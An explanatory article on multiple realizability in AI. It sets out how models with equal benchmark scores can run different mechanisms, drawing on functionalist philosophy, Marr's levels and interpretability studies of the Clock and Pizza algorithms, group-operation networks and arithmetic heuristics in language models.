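# Multiple realizability of AI capabilities: when models reach the same score by different mechanisms

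## Capability scores, mechanisms and multiple realizability

Multiple realizability is the possibility that relevantly different mechanisms produce the same capability or mental state. The idea comes from 1960s philosophy of mind, where the usual example was pain. An octopus and a human may both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common. The idea applies to AI because two models can get the same score on a test but work differently inside. A model's mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps that produce its answers. A mechanism that gives a system a capability is called a realizer of that capability.

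An engineer who knows how one model adds, and where it makes mistakes, would like to use that knowledge on the next model with the same score. If the two models add by different mechanisms, that knowledge may not apply.

### What a capability label covers

"Arithmetic", "reasoning" and "object recognition" are capability labels. People give them to a system for what it gets right, usually on a test made up of many separate questions, or items. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. They sort the capabilities of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, into 14 domains and 91 subskills, and use the scheme to classify 15,934 research papers. The domains come from the study of human cognition and include perception, memory, reasoning and theory of mind. But they state that every domain refers to observable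 behaviour or function, and that they make no claims about internal cognitive mechanisms in any of the definitions. By their definition, a model has "perception" if it can extract and organise the structure in its input, regardless of how it does so.

Defining labels this way makes sense partly because the companies that build many of the leading models do not release their weights (the numbers that a network learns in training), so outsiders often have only behaviour to go on. The drawback, as Fang and colleagues write, is that benchmark scores are "often descriptive but not diagnostic". A model that misses a reasoning item may have reasoned badly, or it may have lost track of something earlier in the text. A model can also reach a right answer in many ways.

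### Two programs that add

Suppose two programs take a test on adding two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such sums, if 47 + 38 and 38 + 47 count separately. One program is a lookup table that stores all 10,000 answers and retrieves the one it needs. The other stores only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. For 47 + 38, it finds 7 + 8 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1. It then finds 4 + 3 = 7, adds the carried 1 and writes 8, which gives 85. Both programs answer every item correctly, so both score 100%.

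The table has no entry for 412 + 356, while the carry program works through one more column and returns 768. A programmer could restore the tie by enlarging the table to a million entries, enough for all pairs of numbers up to 999, but the table would still fail on four-digit numbers. For any finite test of addition, there is a table that passes it. A perfect score therefore shows which answers a system gives on the tested range, but not what it does beyond that range.

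Some critics have described language models as little more than look-up tables with an element of chance. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats this as a dispute about what kind of algorithm the models run. Yetman argues that, for at least part of their behaviour, the models form internal states that stand in for features of the world or of the input, and compute with those states. According to Yetman, such states explain robust behaviour, which holds up under small changes in the surrounding conditions, including conditions that the system never actually meets. The carry program, unlike the table, is robust to changes in the length of the numbers.

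### Putnam's pain and Fodor's money

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to name a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be able to enter that state, and so must any extraterrestrial that turns out to feel pain. Putnam accepted that such a state could exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, into nearly identical structures, and the physical basis of pain might have converged too. But the brain-state theory requires a shared physical state for every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses.

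Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. A table could list, for each internal state of an organism and each combination of sensory inputs, the probability of every next state and every movement. A functional state is a position in such a table, defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever the organism is made of. Putnam took pain to be the state of receiving inputs that play a certain role in this organisation, typically as signals of damage that the organism strongly disvalues. Animals that behave alike can therefore differ in whether they are in pain. If two animals have had all their motor nerves cut, neither moves, but if one has also had its pain fibres cut, only the other feels pain.

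Putnam therefore distinguished behaviour, functional organisation and physical make-up. He thought similar behaviour gives at least some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. The two adding programs show how the first inference can fail, since they behave identically on 10,000 items but are organised differently. Putnam's own thesis was that one functional organisation can take many physical forms. With AI models, the more pressing possibility is often that different functional organisations produce the same score, because a capability label in the style of Fang and colleagues is based only on behaviour.

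Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from pain to whole sciences. His best-known example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. The law covers monetary exchanges, which people can make by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event, but denied that physics has a category that matches "monetary exchange". A physical description covering every case would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike things joined by "or". He thought psychology was probably in the same position. Nervous systems may reach the same psychological end by many neurological means, and a machine with no neurons might satisfy the same psychological description. Fodor thought this did not harm the higher-level science, because useful generalisations can hold of things that share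 nothing of interest physically. Jaegwon Kim later argued that such a mixed category cannot support generalisation at all.

### Marr's levels

Whether two systems work differently depends on how closely one looks. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard account of the levels involved, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level, which he called the computational theory, is what the machine computes and why. The cash register adds because the rules of fair shopping require addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. The next level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits and the rule of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the cash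 register, but with a brain and pencil instead of wires and transistors.

The child and the cash register match on the upper two levels and differ on the lowest. The lookup table and the carry program match only at the top level, and only for numbers up to 99. This is true whether the table is stored on a chip or printed in a book.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a neural network's weights at the lowest level, together with the processors that multiply them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have complete information at that level and want an account of the level above. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

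Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of how to assess consciousness in AI, that each coarser description covers many finer ones. In this modest sense, multiple realizability is part of what it means to describe something at a coarser grain. The researchers distinguish it from Putnam and Fodor's substantive claim that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Finding some internal difference between two models with equal scores is therefore not informative in itself, since two training runs that start from different random numbers will end with different weights. Finding that the models use different algorithms would be informative.

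### Looking inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then adds its results to that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the information at each position. A final step converts the total into logits, the raw scores of all possible next tokens, and the standard softmax function converts those into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit can be split into the contributions of individual heads and MLP blocks, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*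 (2023) sets out.

The same additive design provides a clear example of a difference that does not matter. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, along with all the weight matrices that read from it or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The two versions would do the same thing at each step, even though their weights would look unrelated if compared number by number.

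A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the network. The crude way is ablation, in which they set a component's activity to zero, or to its average, and see what breaks. If they ablate part of a model that is completing "The Colosseum is in", the answer "Rome" may disappear because that part dealt with the landmark, or merely because it registered that the text was English. Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with this example:

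1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activity of one component with the saved activity from the Louvre run.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", then repeat for the other components.

If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Everything the two sentences share, such as the language and the fact that the topic is a location, stays constant.

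Patching altered activity into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while patching normal activity into an altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. When either of two components could produce the behaviour alone, disabling one has little effect, and a researcher may conclude that it was unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this happens in real models, where "backup" attention heads become active when the usual heads are disabled. In one measurement they cite, the backups offset about 70% of the effect of disabling the usual heads. A single model can therefore contain more than one realizer of the same step.

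The circuit found for a task can also depend on the extraction method and the units of analysis. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using two fast automated methods related to patching. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A difference between two models' circuits is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms if the circuits were found by different methods. With heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, a median of 88.6% of the components that mattered for a single item belonged to the circuit common to the task, compared with 3.9% when the units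 were individual neurons.

Researchers also disagree about which of Marr's levels a circuit describes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) assigns circuits and activation patching to the level of implementation, like the study of neurons in a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability to identify the algorithm. Both positions are reasonable, because a list of attention heads shows only where a computation happens, and describing the algorithm requires working out what each head computes. Two models could run the same algorithm in different places, and researchers dispute the formal criteria for when they do.

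### The question and the evidence

A label such as "can add" may pick out one property, or it may cover several different properties that produce the same score. Researchers studying particular cases rely on internal interventions, patterns of error and behaviour on new inputs. The two adding programs illustrate what each kind of evidence can reveal.

Interventions test the mechanism most directly. Changing the table's stored answer for 47 + 38 makes exactly one sum in 10,000 wrong. Changing the carry program's stored value for 7 + 8 from 15 to 14 makes 199 sums wrong, namely all those with a 7 in the first number and an 8 in the same column of the second. Such experiments need access to a model's internals, which for many commercial models only their makers have.

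Anyone who can put questions to a system can observe its errors. Marr wrote that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways", and he and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of evidence from human perception. If the carry program loses its carries, it fails on exactly the 4,500 sums whose final digits add up to ten or more. A table with 4,500 random gaps has the same score, 55%, but its errors have no such pattern. Ku and colleagues cite a real example involving GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A procedure that counted the letters one by one should not be more accurate for round numbers.

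The programs gave different results on the new input 412 + 356, but neither a pass nor a failure on new inputs is enough to identify a program's mechanism. A larger table would also have passed, and a carry program that could display only two digits would have failed even though its algorithm could produce the answer.

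## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza algorithms and whether they differ

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face has the modulus 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Researchers who study small neural networks often use the modulus 59. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and must return the remainder of a + b after division by 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can run them all and record every internal value. This makes the task useful for testing whether networks with the same perfect score also work in the same way. Research published in 2023 concluded that they often do not. Since 2025, a group based largely at McGill University has argued that most of the reported difference does not exist.

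Training on this task often produces "grokking", in which a network gets all its training examples right early, fails on the others for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed small transformers that had grokked and found that they first memorised answers, then gradually built a structured mechanism, and finally lost the memorised part. A single network can therefore change from something like a lookup table to something like a rule while its training score stays the same.

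### Adding angles: the Clock

The mechanism that Nanda and colleagues described turns addition into rotation. The network places each number on a circle. With modulus p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order. If k = 17, each number sits 17 places further round than the one before. The coordinates of a are (cos wa, sin wa), and those of b are (cos wb, sin wb). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the point for the sum:

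cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The wrapping takes care of itself, because p steps always make a whole number of turns. To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies the coordinates of this new point by those of the point at angle wc and adds the two products. By the same identities, the result is

Clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c)).

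A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c gets the highest score. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

On a single circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answers. With p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1, and the answers next to it score 0.994. On the circle with k = 17, those same neighbours score −0.24, so adding the scores from both circles puts the correct answer clearly ahead of them. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed combined five frequencies in this way, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

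### Averaging points: the Pizza

The Clock algorithm has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can compute such products because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the inputs. To see what a network would do without this multiplication, Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer, Model B, with Model A, whose attention weights they fixed at a constant so that each head could only add up information from the two positions. Both models learned the task.

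They worked out that Model A used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre of the circle. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the procedure the Pizza.

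Two things still need correcting. The angle is half of what it should be, and the factor in front may be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values deal with both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t (it is never off by more than 0.17). Absolute values are also easy for a network to compute. Its artificial neurons commonly apply the ReLU function, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The outcome is

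Pizza logit for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's formula multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The extra factor creates a weakness because it is zero when the midpoint is at the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint there, so no procedure that starts from the midpoint can tell these pairs apart, even though their sums are 8, 10 and 12.

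With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but numbers that differ by 29 are nearly opposite on the circle with k = 1. The factor for such a pair is |cos(29π/59)|, or about 0.027, so the circle's scores shrink to less than 3% of their full size. On the circle with k = 2, the factor for the same pair is |cos(58π/59)|, or about 0.999, so the second circle makes up for the small scores on the first. The main circles in Model A had k = 17, 3 and 44, which give factors of 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 for a difference of 29, so the pair's scores are very small only on the circle with k = 3.

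Zhong and colleagues also found extra "accompanying" circles in Model A, on which numbers that are opposite each other on the main circles sit side by side. These extra circles mattered little in the finished network, giving an accuracy of only 16.7% on their own. The researchers suspected they were left over from an early stage of training.

### The measurements of 2023

Zhong and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that Models A and B ran different algorithms. One was gradient symmetricity, which compares how nudging the embedding of a and nudging the embedding of b affect a logit. In a Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the two nudges have the same effect. In a Clock, the effect of nudging one embedding depends on the other, so the effects generally differ. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

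Another measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It divides the typical spread of these logits among pairs with the same a − b by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means a − b largely determines the logit, as the Pizza's extra factor implies, while a value near 1 means a − b hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

The researchers then removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. In Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of the logits from an isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is little support for the Clock, because the two formulas share the term cos(w(a + b − c)), and even the logits of a perfect Pizza would match the Clock formula at roughly 80%.

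Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention of intermediate strength to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. They set the strength with an "attention rate", where 0 gives the constant attention weights of Model A and 1 gives the normal attention of Model B. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low rates mostly measured as Pizzas and those with high rates as Clocks, with a sharp boundary between them. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks, which the researchers attributed to extra width helping the linear layers more than attention.

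Some of Zhong and colleagues' results were less clear-cut. After several tries, they found a network of width 1,024 with normal attention that was a Pizza on both measures. Another network with normal attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

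Taken at face value, this is a clear case of multiple realizability, because networks trained on the same task and the same data reach perfect accuracy with different algorithms. It also counted against the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks converge on similar internal solutions. If that fails for adding two numbers below 59, there is little reason to expect that findings from one large model will carry over to another.

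### A shared template: approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to give one description of all these networks. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13, and the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Below 91, only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

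The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues loosened the idea of a coset. On the circle with k = 17, seven steps of 17 places make 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus one, so numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other. A neuron that responds most strongly to 10 therefore responds almost as strongly to 3 and 17, and a little less to 55 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. On the circle with k = 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the run around 10 is 29, 49, 10, 30, 50. Again, only 10 is on both lists. Real neurons respond over a wider arc, and their responses fade towards its ends, so the network adds up graded responses, whereas the theorem uses the intersection of exact lists.

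McCracken and colleagues prove that, for frequencies drawn at random, the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus n, or O(log n). By their formula, six circles are enough for n = 59 if the correct answer must beat every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score with at least 95% probability. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies the networks used also grew roughly logarithmically.

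The account rests on "simple neurons", whose input is a cosine wave in a plus a cosine wave in b, both with the same frequency. This form fitted the first layer well in standalone MLPs and in transformers with constant or normal attention. In the standalone MLPs, replacing neurons in every layer with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100%. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, all the kinds of network favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. This is some evidence that the comparison with the theorem is more than a loose analogy.

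The unification is abstract. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of points that programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits might compute the features the template requires. The template excludes some mechanisms, such as a table of stored answers, but both Clocks and Pizzas fit it, so it cannot show whether the two differ.

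### The disc and the torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, several of the same researchers make the stronger claim that networks with constant attention and networks with normal attention run the same algorithm, and that it looks like the Pizza (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025).

Their argument begins with the simple neuron. Its input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are phases, which set where each wave peaks. If φ and ψ are equal, the input can be rewritten as

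cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb).

Only the two sums in brackets depend on a and b. Together, all the neurons that share this frequency therefore receive only two numbers about the inputs, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all pairs (a, b), these numbers fill a disc. If the phases of a and b are independent, the neurons together receive four numbers, both coordinates of a and both of b. The plot is then a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and another for b. Adding each coordinate of a to the matching coordinate of b flattens the torus into the disc.

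A Clock would look different from either. Its attention layer would already have computed the angle of a + b, so the points would lie on a circle with an empty middle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, and plotted the inputs to the neurons of a single frequency. Both plots were discs, and in both networks two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training on this task. (Other researchers have reported a Clock in language models that add ordinary numbers.)

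They then checked the phases in a large set of one-layer networks of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with normal attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them. The size of the set is unclear, because the main text describes 703 networks across all four kinds, while two appendices describe 703 of each kind, or 2,812 in total.

For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal where a = b. In both kinds of transformer and in the MLPs that add, the pairs clustered on or near the diagonal. In the concatenating MLPs they spread widely, as a torus requires. The researchers compared these distributions using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 between transformers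 with normal attention and concatenating MLPs. The torus also helps explain a 2023 result that Zhong and colleagues could not. When they tried concatenation in a side experiment, they found very high distance irrelevance and a logit pattern similar but not identical to the Clock's.

The transformers are close but not identical, and even the difference of 0.03 is statistically significant. In Appendix E, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-test the older measures, and the results support their conclusion less than their summary suggests. They computed gradient symmetricity for all 59³ combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had estimated it from 100 random ones. The two kinds of transformer overlapped substantially, and neither measure could always tell them apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are very close on every measure, but their table puts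 the difference at 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, and labels the latter "very strong". By gradient symmetricity, constant-attention transformers were even further from the MLPs that add (1.27) than from normal transformers, although all three are supposed to be nearly the same.

One of the 2023 results is also hard to reconcile with a shared disc. With only one circle left, Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, whereas a network that relied on the disc alone should do worst on nearly opposite numbers. Another appendix of the December paper may explain part of this result. In transformers with normal attention, a few first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b as well as the usual waves in a and in b. A Clock would compute this kind of term. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak non-linearity, too weak to give every neuron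 such a term. On that reading, a "Clock" network is mostly a Pizza with a small Clock-like contribution, and the sharp boundary of 2023 separates networks with different amounts of that contribution. This seems to be the best account of the evidence so far, though two such networks can still be told apart.

### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a parallel debate about a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering a list, and a list of five items has 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Both this task and modular addition belong to group theory, the study of operations that combine two elements into a third and can always be undone.

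Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks, in effect a generalised Clock. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements. To score a candidate c, the network would multiply the matrices of a and b by the inverse of c's matrix and take the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The trace is greatest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is correct. In modular addition the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit.

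Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that respond to cosets, and no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number recording whether a permutation is even or odd. Suppose a neuron tracks whether the combined permutation moves the item in slot 1 to slot 5. The permutation that acts first moves that item to some slot j, and the other permutation moves whatever is in some slot i to slot 5, so the item ends up in slot 5 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives one number that depends on i and another that depends on j, and training sets these numbers so that they cancel when i = j. Twenty-five such yes-or-no facts, one for each pair of slots, identify any permutation of five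 items.

Stander and colleagues backed this up with interventions on 128 networks. A ReLU neuron outputs zero both when its inputs cancel and when their sum is negative, so it needs a partner with the opposite signs, and together the two compute an absolute value. When the researchers replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, accuracy was 100% and the average loss, a measure of error, fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the coset account predicts but the matrix account does not.

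Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described part of the same structure. For example, each permutation of four items corresponds to a matrix that maps a tetrahedron onto itself by shuffling its four corners. A neuron that measures the position of one corner along a fixed direction has both of the disputed properties. It depends on the entries of a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and it takes the same value for all permutations that send the corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that having both properties is equivalent to having this structure.

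They also tested the explanations unusually strictly, reasoning that someone who understands a network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy for it faster than by trying every input. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The coset explanation alone gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. Their combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, and some seemed to have learned a poorer solution with larger weights. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results were in the same direction as in the original study. Such interventions can refute a proposed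 mechanism, but passing them provides only modest support for it.

These results also bear on modular addition. McCracken and colleagues cite the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues when they conjecture that networks learn approximate cosets in every group task. If cosets are only half of the description for permutations, the conjecture may be true but still omit much of what the networks do.

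### The differences that remain

Publications from 2026 have not settled on one view. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents trigonometric identities as the algorithm that grokked networks learn. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) cites Clock and Pizza as a case of different algorithms. Researchers agree that the networks learn circles, and Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) offer a reason for this in *Beyond Neural Collapse*. With 97 possible answers, a network could keep the answers as far apart as possible by spreading them over 96 dimensions, whereas a circle needs only two. Tan and colleagues calculate that the 96-dimensional arrangement improves the training objective by a small, fixed amount, while the circle reduces the penalty on large weights by an amount that grows with the number of answers. Above a certain penalty strength,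 the circle therefore gives the better value of the training objective.

The clearest remaining difference in mechanism is between disc and torus, and it depends on how the network receives its inputs. A network that adds the two embeddings gets a disc, while one that keeps them side by side can have a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard these as two ways of computing the same overall map from a pair of angles to their sum. That view is reasonable if an algorithm is an abstract template, but it is less convincing for anyone who, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, expects an explanation to match a network's intermediate steps, because the disc loses information that the torus keeps. Because of this loss, removing some of a disc network's circles should cause errors mainly on pairs that are nearly opposite on the remaining circles, as it did in Model A. A torus network damaged in the same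 way should show no such pattern.

Networks also differ in which frequencies they use and how many. McCracken and colleagues report that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency, which is 29 for the modulus 59. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and they do not know why. Permutation networks differ instead in which irreducible representations they use, meaning those that cannot be split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues found that the choice was arbitrary for any given network, and therefore reported "mixed evidence for universality". Wu and colleagues explain part of the pattern. Two of the representations for five items use matrices of the same size, but one needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100, and networks learn the one that needs fewer neurons much more often. According to *Math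 for AI safety* (2026), the selection still varies from one random starting point to the next, and researchers discover it only after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses learning theory to study whether a network trained on any finite group will discover that group's irreducible representations.

Differences at the level of individual neurons can matter even when the algorithm is the same. Sager and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same computation with waves, and none produced a Pizza. Their networks received the two numbers side by side, so the absence of Pizzas is expected from the torus result and doesn't show what happens in transformers. The number of neurons involved in the computation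 did vary. Networks trained with the standard rule used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer and reached 99.8% test accuracy. Those trained with a modified rule, which gives every neuron a learning signal of equal size, used about 254 and reached 97.6%. The networks that used more neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while those that used fewer later learned modular subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle neurons.

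## Ordinary addition in language models: heuristics or a single algorithm

Unlike the small networks trained only on modular addition, large language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about what they learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover some inputs and whose combined outputs give the answer, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. About three months later, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that the models place numbers on circles and add by rotation, as in the Clock.

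The two teams studied nearly the same models. Both used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, open models with six to seven billion weights. Nikankin and colleagues also studied Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), while Kantamneni and Tegmark used the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), in its review of the field, puts the two results in opposing camps, one algorithmic and one heuristic.

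Both teams studied sums that a model answers without writing out any working, and used only numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens. For Llama 3, that means numbers up to about 1,000. The model therefore receives 226 as one symbol, not as three digits. It must also output the whole answer at once, so it cannot write the digits from right to left as people do on paper.

### How Llama 3 8B completes "226 − 68 ="

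Nikankin and colleagues used this subtraction as their running example. To find the circuit, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from a prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =".

The first MLP block adds information to each number. For instance, one of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8, and another to numbers above 100. A few attention heads then copy this information to the last position, the equals sign. One head copies from the first number, one from the minus sign and one from the second number. The MLP blocks at the last position build up the answer, starting at about layer 16 of 32.

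To check the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the correct answer's logit remained. On a scale from 0 (every component replaced) to 1 (the intact model), the circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four basic operations. In the later MLP blocks, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high.

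Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to a digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.

Rules like these can together identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. A rule for results from 150 to 180 supports 31 numbers. Among these, a rule for results that end in 8 supports only 158, 168 and 178. A rule for results that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 supports 158 but not the other two. If each rule adds a little to the logits of the numbers it supports, 158 gets the highest logit.

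Nikankin and colleagues drew up their list of rule types after looking at many neurons. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts covered by the rule overlapped by at least 60% with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. This figure depends on the researchers' own choice of rule types and threshold, so their two knockout experiments are stronger evidence.

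In one experiment, researchers silenced every neuron that followed a given rule. Accuracy on prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. In the other, they started from a single prompt, identified the rules that should apply to it, and silenced the neurons that followed those rules most closely. This reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons that followed other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

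The researchers also asked why the mechanism sometimes fails. They compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered wrongly. The prompts with wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. The mistakes therefore seem to happen because the neurons contribute too little to the correct answer, not because no rules cover the prompt.

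The rules in Pythia-6.9B built up gradually during training. Silencing them reduced accuracy from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic onward. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced some other mechanism. The grokking networks, by contrast, memorised answers first and then built a structured mechanism.
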